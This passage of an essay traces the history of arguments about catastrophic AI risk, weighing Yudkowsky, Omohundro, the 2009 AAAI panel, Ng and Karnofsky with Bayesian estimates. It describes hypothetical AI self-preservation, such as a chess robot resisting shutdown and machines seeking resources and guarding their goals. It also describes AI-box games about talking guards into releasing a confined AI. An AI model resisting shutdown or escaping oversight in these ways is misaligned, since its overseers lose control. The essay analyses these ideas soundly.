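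There were also fewer independent sources for the warning than people giving it. Good had worked with Turing. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay made the idea popular, drew heavily on Good, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed their views among people who had read Vinge. By Goldman's standard, their agreement counts for much less than if all five had reached the same conclusion separately. Wiener came to it by a different route, through the problem of stating a purpose correctly. The American judge Richard Posner, who discussed the danger in a 2004 book on catastrophes, apparently also reached it independently, though that judgement comes from Yudkowsky's institute.

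### From mailing lists to an institute

The organised movement grew out of mailing lists rather than university computing departments. In 1991 the Extropians, technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits, launched a list where people worked out many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. Another list, SL4, took its name from the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of how shocking people find ideas about the future.

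Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. He was 20 and had attended neither high school nor university. Until 2006 the institute said its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it originally meant to build self-improving AI as well as warn about it.

The institute did badly by the test of standing. Even Martin Rees, an eminent astronomer who gave civilisation poor odds of surviving the century, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. But besides Yudkowsky, an observer could consult Bostrom, who ran a research institute at Oxford, and Omohundro, who had been a professor of computer science. Omohundro was not entirely independent of the institute either, since he had spoken at its 2007 conference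 and credited one of his points to Carl Shulman, a member of Yudkowsky's circle.

Outsiders could not check some of the institute's evidence. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played the part of an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person in a typed conversation to let it out. He won the first three games and later admitted losing two others, but he kept the conversations secret. The wins suggest that human guards are less reliable than they expect to be, though the guards in these games were volunteers already interested in the subject.

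### The argument, premise by premise

No single work of the period sets out the whole argument as a list of premises. The list below draws on Bostrom's early papers, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), which circulated as a draft for two years before publication.

| Premise | Support by 2008 |
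|---|---|
| People will build machines much more intelligent than themselves | Mostly assumed |
| High intelligence does not bring humane goals with it | Argued at length |
| Such a machine will pursue its goals as consistently as an ideal economic agent | Argued from a theorem, with a gap |
| Almost any goal will give it reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources | Argued, on the assumption that it is such an agent |
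| Its makers will not know how to give it the goals they want | Argued from examples |
| It could become powerful before people could stop it | Argued by analogy, and disputed |

Yudkowsky supported the first premise mainly by showing that minds could be much more intelligent than ours. He wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human, and that there is no reason to think human brains are near the top. This doesn't establish when a machine might surpass us. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, granted that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades. They argued that nobody could rule it out either, and that with so much at stake it was worth preparing.

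The case for the second premise was the most developed. Complex biological machinery has to be nearly universal within a species, because an adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population, would appear complete in only one individual in 1,024. Humans therefore share the same basic emotions, and since every powerful mind our ancestors met was human, we expect other minds to work like ours. Yudkowsky's example is a magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed, without asking why, that an insect would find her attractive. An AI would share no evolutionary history with us, and Yudkowsky thought two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Bostrom had illustrated the point in 2003 with a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into a paperclip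 factory.

This argument shows that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but not that a bad goal is likely. Engineers build machines for a purpose, test them, and discard the ones that don't work as intended, rather than picking designs at random.

Omohundro supplied the next two premises, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the short version. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will travel in circles, using up time and energy, and never be better off by your own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can avoid every trap of this kind only if it behaves as though it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility:

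expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Omohundro argued that a machine that can rewrite its own code will look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, so it will come to resemble this ideal agent.

Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and its operator wants to switch it off. If it submits, it wins no more games. If it resists, it has a 60% chance of staying on and winning another 1,000, or an expected 600 wins (the figures are invented). The robot will therefore resist, although nobody gave it a desire to survive. For similar reasons, it has motives to protect its goals from alteration, improve itself, and acquire energy and matter, regardless of who gets hurt.

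Awarding the robot 700 points for submitting would make it obey, but would also give it a reason to provoke the operator into switching it off whenever it expects to win fewer than 700 more games. Burden and colleagues describe later work that found a drawback however such a reward is set.

Omohundro was open about some of his assumptions. He defined an intelligent system as one that acts to achieve a goal, and he proposed to "proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". He also listed three exceptions to the rule that a machine will protect its goals, such as a machine that adopts a taste for revenge to deter its enemies. The larger gap in his argument is that the theorem can't show that a machine will resist shutdown unless one also assumes that its goals concern the state of the world over a long future. Any behaviour, including lying still or switching oneself off on request,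 maximises some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah later popularised a similar objection, but a careful reader could have raised it in 2008. Burden and colleagues also point out that humans are intelligent without obviously maximising anything.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, later researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, called these arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Omohundro had also claimed less than his chess robot might suggest, and his position was close to the modest claim. He described the drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, and concluded that people must design such systems with great care.

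Yudkowsky supported the premise about human goals with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that any superintelligence could tell such a picture from a happy person.

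In June 2006, Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard on a mailing list that the machine would know the difference but have no reason to care. He argued that while the machine was weak it could not make such pictures, so its trainers would never have had a chance to mark them as wrong. By the time it could make them, it would be too late to correct it. He compared this to the story, probably a legend, of a neural network that was trained to spot tanks for the army but learned the wrong pattern. He explained how training could go wrong, but not how often it would.

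Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it were true, would have given the conclusion about a 26% chance. At 50% each, it would have been about 1.6%. Reasonable readers could differ that much about every step, so reading the argument carefully was not enough to settle the matter.

### Hanson's objection

The last premise, about speed, received the most thorough public criticism. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked in AI research, debated it with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that exchange and its follow-ups.

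Hanson opened by imagining a company called UberTool, which makes tools that improve its other tools and asks investors for money, claiming that it will soon outgrow the world economy. He asked why anyone who would not believe this of UberTool should believe it of an AI project. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had set out to build tools that would help his team make better tools. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team did not take over the world because the tools left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that improved its own intelligence would be changing the thing that does the improving.

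Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario. A small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. He pointed out that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, and that a modest change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who cannot do science at all. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what Hanson called content, the mass of knowledge a mind has to acquire. A short genome does not settle the disagreement, because a short program may still need enormous computing power and a great deal of data before it can do anything useful.

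The debate is good evidence of how Yudkowsky responded to criticism. He answered a capable opponent at length and in public, where readers could compare their arguments. He had also offered Hibbard a footnote in the chapter linking to any rebuttal, and told him that his own early design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was a fair example of what not to do. He still scored lower by Anderson's standard because he had published very little in peer-reviewed AI journals.

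### The forecasts

Yudkowsky's track record was worse. The fullest account of its failures appeared only in 2022, in AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute.

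In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The institute was also developing a programming language, Flare, to build it with. According to its documentation, which Yudkowsky may have written, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Flare never came into use. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought a few brilliant people with the right theory might be enough to build the AI.

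An observer in December 2008 could not have called all of this a failure, because the 2010 deadlines were still more than a year away. But the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky meant showed no sign of arriving, and the institute had produced nothing close to a thinking machine. By then he had disowned most of his work from before 2002. Garfinkel thinks this doesn't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky mainly regretted underestimating the danger of AI and the difficulty of making it safe. He had not discussed why he had been so confident about dates and his own designs.

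Garfinkel says that he deliberately chose bad examples and that a complete survey would look better. He had not read some of the technical documents he mentions, and thought there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something. He also notes that Hanson made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. Some of Garfinkel's criticisms depend on what happened in AI after 2008, so they cannot count against someone judging at the time.

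Garfinkel does not dismiss AI risk either. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high. He objected to taking Yudkowsky's near-certainty on trust.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who do original work. He argued that most people who look better have never made a large claim, and that Yudkowsky had found important questions before almost anyone else. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but denied that this was a reason to give his probabilities unusual weight. The two positions are compatible, because Ngo gives a reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments and Garfinkel gives a reason to distrust his probabilities. In 2008 Ngo's point mattered more, because the main question was still whether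 the subject was worth anyone's time.

### A rough estimate

Bayes' rule can combine this evidence about the strong claim. One observer might start with a 2% probability that the claim is true, close to the success rate implied by the remembered warnings after allowing for forgotten false alarms. Another, who thinks warnings about powerful new technologies prove right more often than that, might start at 10%.

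Suppose that a coherent argument with precedents among experts is three times as likely to accompany a true warning as a false one, and that willingness to debate critics in public is 1.5 times as likely. Suppose also that failed forecasts and a lack of technical results are each half as likely to accompany a true warning as a false one, a ratio of 0.5. These four figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

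3 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.125

An observer with a prior of 2% starts with odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 1.125 gives a probability of about 2.2%. An observer who starts at 10% ends at about 11%, so the reading barely changes either estimate.

| Likelihood ratios | Product | Starting from 2% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four halved | 0.07 | 0.14% | 0.8% |
| As given | 1.125 | 2.2% | 11% |
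| All four doubled | 18 | 27% | 67% |

An error of a factor of two is small for a guessed ratio. If the four errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, but someone who likes or dislikes the institute will tend to err in the same direction each time. An admirer could defend doubling the two lower ratios, since that only means treating the failed forecasts and the missing results as no evidence either way. The observer can learn from the tests what to look for, but not how much weight to give each finding, and here the weights matter more than the findings.

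Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. These probably aren't. A small, untrained group that overestimated itself would produce both failed forecasts and no results, so the two may be largely the same evidence. Counting them once, at 0.5, raises the answers to about 4.4% and 20%. A gifted writer would likewise produce both a coherent argument and a good performance in debate. Counting only the argument, and keeping the other ratios at their original values, lowers the answers to about 1.5% and 7.7%. The prior can overlap with the evidence too. Someone who chose 10% because Turing and Good had shared the worry has already counted the expert forebears, and should not also multiply by 3 for them.

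Another problem with the ratio for failed forecasts is that it reflects Yudkowsky's reliability more than the truth of the claim. His record is a reason to discount what he asks people to take on trust, such as his estimates of how soon or how probable something is. It has almost no bearing on whether a machine with the goal of winning chess games has a reason to avoid being switched off. Readers can work that out for themselves, and Good had seen it before Yudkowsky was born. An observer who relied only on the published arguments should have used a ratio close to 1.

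### Research without belief

The observer should think the strong claim is almost certainly false, but a probability as low as 2.2% isn't reason enough to ignore it. Good wrote in 1970 that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was worth discussing because the consequences would be so large.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the claim has a 2% chance of being true and that, if it is true, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. Suppose also that $100 million of research would have a 1% chance of preventing that disaster. With 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, the research would save 670,000 lives on average, at about $150 each. If it were a hundred times less effective, it would cost $15,000 per life, still far less than rich countries routinely spend to save one.

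Calculations like this should make people suspicious, because they support acting on almost any warning of extinction, however feeble. The weakest figure in this one is the effectiveness of the research, since nobody in 2008 knew what kind of research would help. But looking into a warning often takes little effort. Physicists looked into Wagner's fear about the Large Hadron Collider, although hardly any of them shared it, and found good reasons for confidence. Researchers had no evidence about AI comparable to the survival of white dwarfs, but they could at least have checked whether Omohundro's argument was sound and whether anyone knew how to build a machine that would accept being switched off.

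The case for research did not necessarily justify giving money to the Singularity Institute. For its first six years the institute's declared purpose was to build a self-improving AI, and if its warning was correct, this was among the most dangerous things it could attempt. An observer might reasonably have preferred to pay established computer scientists to study the question.

The difference between a 2% risk and near-certainty matters most when money for AI research has to be taken from other causes. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Shah compared how different probabilities of extinction from AI would affect the value of preventing human extinction by a pandemic, which is worth little if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. Pandemic work keeps half its value if the chance of that is 50%, and one ten-thousandth if it is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky. At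 2%, it keeps 98% of its value, so an observer in 2008 could have supported some research on AI without taking much from other causes.

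## The 2009 expert panel that found the concern unconvincing

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up an expert panel on the long-term effects of AI. The New York Times reported in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he thought AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement, because people who worried about intelligent machines were attracting so much attention.

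The panel did very well by the test of standing. AAAI lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a race across the Mojave Desert; and Andrew Ng of Stanford. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell co-chaired it. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not members.

Among other things, AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. The members conferred by phone and email for months, and 19 of them met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms.

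### What the panel concluded

Panel members presented their findings at a conference in July. Campbell (2009) reports in *Smart machines* that they all agreed human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future.

The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), followed in August and described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Its members also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Some panelists thought that researchers needed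 to define an intelligence explosion better, and that technical work would help them judge how likely one was.

It is odd to propose reassuring the public that an event is unlikely when some fellow panellists think the event still needs a proper definition. The interim report also left out most of the reasons the scientists were comfortable. The final report had still not appeared when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim report in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

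### The reasons they gave

Horvitz and Selman attributed the concern to lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists. They named Ray Kurzweil, who expected a technological utopia, and Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey built-in laws. They named nobody who had argued that advanced AI would be hard to control, although AAAI's instructions to the panel had cited I. J. Good. Their account of where most public anxiety came from was probably fair, but treating it as a reason to disbelieve the warning would be the genetic fallacy. Their account also grouped utopians with pessimists, even though finding Kurzweil's utopia absurd doesn't help anyone judge whether Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off.

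The field's slow progress was a better reason for doubt. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, and they contrasted this with the urgent situation the biologists had faced in 1975. Researchers had been hoping for thinking machines for half a century, and Yudkowsky's early dates were about to pass. Campbell reports a similar reason for doubting an explosion, that no existing project seemed likely to produce a machine that could improve itself. Both points suggest that any danger was distant, but neither shows that people could control such a machine once they had built it. They could reassure a panelist who thought human-level AI was 1,000 years away, but not one who thought it was 20 years away.

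David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, did not share the general scepticism about an intelligence explosion. He told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that a chain reaction of self-improving machines could begin within a couple of decades and would definitely begin eventually. Fortnow (2009) disagreed in *The Singularity*, but only because he believed people think in ways computers never can. That belief is hard to reconcile with the panel's unanimous view that human-level AI was possible. McAllester did not predict a catastrophe in this conversation, so he may still have agreed with his colleagues about control.

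The panel was more willing to prepare for criminals using AI than for runaway machines. Horvitz and Selman knew of no one who had used AI to study victims and attack them in sophisticated ways, but they recommended research on defences before any evidence of such attacks appeared. This difference is defensible, because criminals already wrote computer viruses and had obvious motives, while nobody had seen a machine resist its operators. Still, the members did not think a lack of incidents was reason enough to wait.

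AI researchers also had an interest in keeping the public calm. Barbara Grosz, a panel member, asked in her 2015 slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* whether anxiety about loss of control might lead to a shutdown of important research. Her worry is reasonable and doesn't show that the panel's verdict was biased, but a layperson who trusted the Singularity Institute less because it raised money from alarm should also have trusted the panel a little less.

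### What deference would have advised

Deferring to the panel meant rejecting the strong claim, which was sensible advice in 2009. The advice on the modest claim was less clear, because the panel never put a number on "low likelihood". Research would be urgent if the chance of catastrophe were 5%, but not if it were one in a billion. A layperson who followed Lewis and moved nearly all the way to the experts' view would not have known which probability to accept.

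A donor might have paid established computer scientists to work on verification after reading the whole interim report, but would probably have funded nothing after hearing only the proposed message to the public. Funding such work is a good part of what the modest claim recommends.

Bayes' rule can roughly estimate how far the verdict should have moved the observer who put the strong claim at 2.2%. Suppose, using invented figures, that a panel like this would be sceptical 90% of the time if the claim were false and 70% of the time if it were true, because its members judge mainly by the state of current technology. The observer's estimate would then fall to about 1.7%. If the members had examined the outsiders' argument closely, they might have been sceptical only 30% of the time if the claim were true, and the estimate would fall to about 0.7%. That lower estimate would roughly triple the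 cost of saving a life in the earlier calculation about research, but the research would still look cheap. The 25 members debated the question together and were looking for a consensus, so the panel's size does not multiply the effect 25 times.

### Why Selman's colleagues changed their minds

Selman later described the panel in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of talk slides published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He recalls a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and panelists found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

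Selman wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after more than 50 years of effort. Researchers had developed many techniques for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something would give the machine a description of its surroundings. Nothing did this well, so even Thrun's prize-winning car had driven "blind", in Selman's word. Once neural networks could recognise images and speech, researchers could connect them to those older techniques. The core ideas behind the networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more data and computing power. Many specialists had given up on them, and Selman admits that the field did not foresee their success.

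This undermined the panel's best reason for comfort. It did little to vindicate the outsiders, because machines that can see may still be easy to control. Selman says the researchers were responding to progress in their own laboratories, and he does not credit Yudkowsky's or Omohundro's arguments with persuading them. His "good fraction" was an impression, though later surveys measured researchers' views more carefully.

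At least one computer scientist saw the report's weakness before most of his colleagues changed their views. In a reply printed with the 2012 version, Itamar Arel said the report reflected the field's disappointment and frustration. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, mentioned deep learning as a promising approach, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could be a historic mistake.

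Selman found no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically, but nobody could easily restrict AI techniques that other people needed for automated driving. Under the heading "Friendly AI", a term Yudkowsky had used for his own project, Selman proposed building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them.

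### Horvitz, Dietterich and Etzioni

Other members changed their views less. The panel led to the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford, which Horvitz founded. Its founding memo included loss of control among its topics, but in January 2015 Horvitz told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Grosz's slides from that year list "differences of opinion" within the field about loss of control, which is more cautious than the panel's overall scepticism in 2009.

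Tom Dietterich said in 2009 that the singularity was perhaps "not the biggest of our worries". In 2015 he and Horvitz published an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, that supplied some of the argument missing from the interim report. They wrote that a runaway intelligence explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, which limits how efficiently any program can learn and reason. They allowed that self-improvement might still produce large jumps in ability. This is a proper objection to the outsiders' premise about speed, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a machine could far exceed human ability without coming close to those limits.

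Oren Etzioni, who was on the panel but not among those at Asilomar, remained the more outspoken sceptic. In 2016 he argued in *MIT Technology Review* that most experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. He relied on a small survey in which most respondents thought it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive, which is again an answer about timing. In 2020 he proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as fully self-driving cars that would warn us that human-level AI was approaching. This was an improvement, because he was telling readers in advance what would count against his view.

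### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, who attended the Asilomar weekend in 2009, produced the best-known dismissal of AI risk. In a February 2015 interview, reproduced as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might have to deal with either problem in hundreds of years, he said, but working on them now was not productive. A year later, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), he didn't object to committees that studied the subject but did not want to be on one.

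The comparison implies that people who work now on a problem centuries away will probably waste their time, because they can't know what it will look like. Ng argued that human-level AI was distant because translation programs were trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people. But he did not give a clear answer when the interviewer asked what might happen within 40 years, although his own panel's estimates had started at 20 years.

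Overpopulation on Mars also differs from the problem of controlling AI because it would build up slowly after people had settled there, and the settlers could see it coming. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, pointed out that it makes no sense to work on Martian overpopulation until several other things have happened. But some work on controlling AI did make sense in 2015, including the safeguards Selman was proposing. Ng was also mostly answering a different claim, since he spoke of software becoming sentient or evil, and a chess robot could resist shutdown to win more games without being either.

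Ng responded to criticism better in 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed a statement on extinction risk. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he respected people who disagreed and so felt obliged to keep an open mind and consult some of them. He did not change his conclusion, and in September 2026 he called extinction fears "much more science fiction than science" (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*).

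By October 2026 he had a different argument. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) he compared AI to aeroplanes, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He discussed an attack by OpenAI's software agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, as a set of engineering problems. The aeroplane comparison is a serious objection to the strong claim, provided people survive each failure and can see what went wrong. But he also granted that important engineering work was needed to "corral" AI systems, which brings him close to the modest claim, and he no longer treats control as a problem too remote to work on.

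### Labels and objections

Many people dismissed AI risk with a label rather than an argument like Ng's. Mockers called belief in the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", and others called Yudkowsky's followers a cult. Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Such a label can stand for a real objection, but nobody can judge the objection until someone spells it out.

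| Label | Objection it may stand for | What the objection would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | The idea seems plausible because films have made it familiar | Trust in one's own sense that it is plausible |
| Religion, "rapture of the nerds" | People readily believe in the end of the world, whatever the evidence | The weight of the number of believers |
| Cult | Members copy their leader's opinions | The weight of their agreement |
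| Pascal's mugging | Enormous stakes cannot justify acting on a tiny probability | The case for research, if the probability is tiny |
| Hype, regulatory capture | Companies profit from alarm | The companies' own testimony |

Hanson's case against a sudden explosion, Hibbard's reply about smiling faces and the 2015 point about computational complexity all address a premise of the outsiders' argument, and none depends on who the outsiders were. But these objections don't address whether a machine would have reasons to resist its operators.

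Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky himself named in 2007, needs the most care because it is a real problem in decision theory. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that, even after you multiply it by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth, the expected deaths seem to justify paying him. Any decision rule that requires you to pay is flawed.

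Whether AI risk is a case of this depends on the probabilities. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the research would prevent everyone's death was 2% × 50% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. That is small, but people sensibly wear seat belts on journeys with a far lower chance of a fatal crash. The objection is stronger against the 1%, the weakest of those figures. If the research had a one-in-a-billion chance of working, the comparison with the mugger would be fair.

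In 2009, critics usually accused people who warned about AI of credulity. The warnings have since moved from hobbyists to executives, and in 2026 the accusation is often greed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic, the AI company he runs, of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Ng argues that companies talk up the danger to impress investors and get governments to block free competitors. If Ng is right, the companies' warnings deserve less weight, but greed can't explain why Good and Wiener gave similar warnings when they had no AI company to promote.

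Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same accusation and put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. If he meant that literally, no experiment or accident could raise his estimate, because under Bayes' rule a prior of zero stays at zero however large the likelihood ratio.

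## Two careful doubters who changed their minds: Holden Karnofsky and Scott Aaronson

Some people who doubted the warning about AI were open to evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who assessed charities, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, both explained publicly why they were unconvinced and later explained what had changed their minds.

### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and had received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute. He responded with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought donors would probably do more for the institute's mission by withholding their money, and he separated his objections to its argument from his objections to its competence.

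The institute wanted to learn how to build a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligent machine whose goals fit human values. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its design was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched the machine on. The proof, the definition of safety, or the machine's picture of the world could contain a mistake, and by the institute's own reasoning a small mistake would be enough to cause catastrophe. Cryptographers have been proving systems secure for decades, and some of their proofs still turn out to be wrong.

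That is a gloomier view of superintelligent machines than the institute's own. It counts against the remedy and leaves the warning standing.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, the tool. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it, while a tool makes the same calculation and shows the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it has no goal that tricking anyone into following it would serve. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like this by default, because practically all software did. As long as programmers could separate the calculation from the action, they could leave out the instruction to act. He complained that the institute assumed AI would be an agent, and noted that Omohundro had included goals in his definition of AI. Yudkowsky had once argued that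 even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this too vague to answer his objection.

Finally, he thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He argued that specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He didn't rely on the more familiar doubts about whether such an AI was coming soon or would be powerful enough to take over. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the case strong enough to invest in.

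His complaints about the organisation were harsher. He thought it had few accomplishments and no impressive endorsements, and that it avoided tests it might fail. Its two best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to him to disagree with its views. He saw little evidence for its staff's belief that they were unusually rational, and he thought they often attributed other people's disagreement to inferior rationality. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Most of this matters to a donor and has no bearing on whether advanced AI would be hard to control, but Karnofsky also took the lack of endorsements as evidence against the argument.

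The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed" in clear writing. He put the point about tools in the second group, so he thought Karnofsky was wrong about it but conceded that the institute had failed to answer it. He conceded nearly everything about past management. He wrote in the comments that many things the institute had neglected, such as keeping a database of donors, were in a *For Dummies* book on nonprofits. As an intern in 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. His reply was very good by the test of response to criticism.

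Karnofsky still thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, and he suggested that committed donors set money aside for it until better organisations appeared. He later recalled that he had believed since 2007 that the issue deserved more serious attention than it was getting. He was therefore always close to the modest claim, and his change of mind was smaller than it looks.

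### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was funding work on AI risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described how this had come about. In 2012 he had assumed that any important question has a community of experts. Since hardly any experts endorsed the institute's argument, he inferred that they had a strong reply but hadn't bothered to give it. His best guess was that the reply had to do with tools and agents.

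In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it a clearer, more careful version of what the institute had been saying for years. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden reply did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

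This is a sound reason to stop deferring, but it is an odd kind of evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2012 he was 90% sure that experts had a decisive reply, and thought the danger had a 20% chance of being serious if they didn't. His overall estimate would have been 2%. When he found out that there was no reply, he would have raised it to 20% without learning anything new about machines. The 20% comes entirely from his own opinion of the argument, which he had for years felt unqualified to judge.

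He also came to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, would probably make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had been counting on being able to see how a system reached its answers, and deep learning made that hard.

Some of Karnofsky's views did not change. He still rejected arguments that amounted to Pascal's mugging, though he now thought key people at the institute didn't rely on them either. He still thought people worried about AI gave too little weight to testing their ideas against results. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and had a good deal of sympathy for people who held his old view.

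Friendship played some part in this. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and through him heard more of what its circle thought. In the Open Philanthropy account, he called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. People are poor judges of how such things influence them, but the dates support him to some extent. He had been talking to the institute's supporters since 2007, and Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists recorded conversations from 2011 with the institute and with one of its major donors, Jaan Tallinn. Those conversations made him more confident in his objections. The people who changed his mind were mostly in AI, and he learned about their colleagues from them, although he heard this second-hand from friends.

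A bigger weakness is that two of his changes of mind supported each other. He came to trust the community around the institute partly because it had seen AI risk early, and he gave its arguments about AI risk more weight partly because he trusted it. He acknowledged that his changes of view had driven one another, so they don't count as separate reasons.
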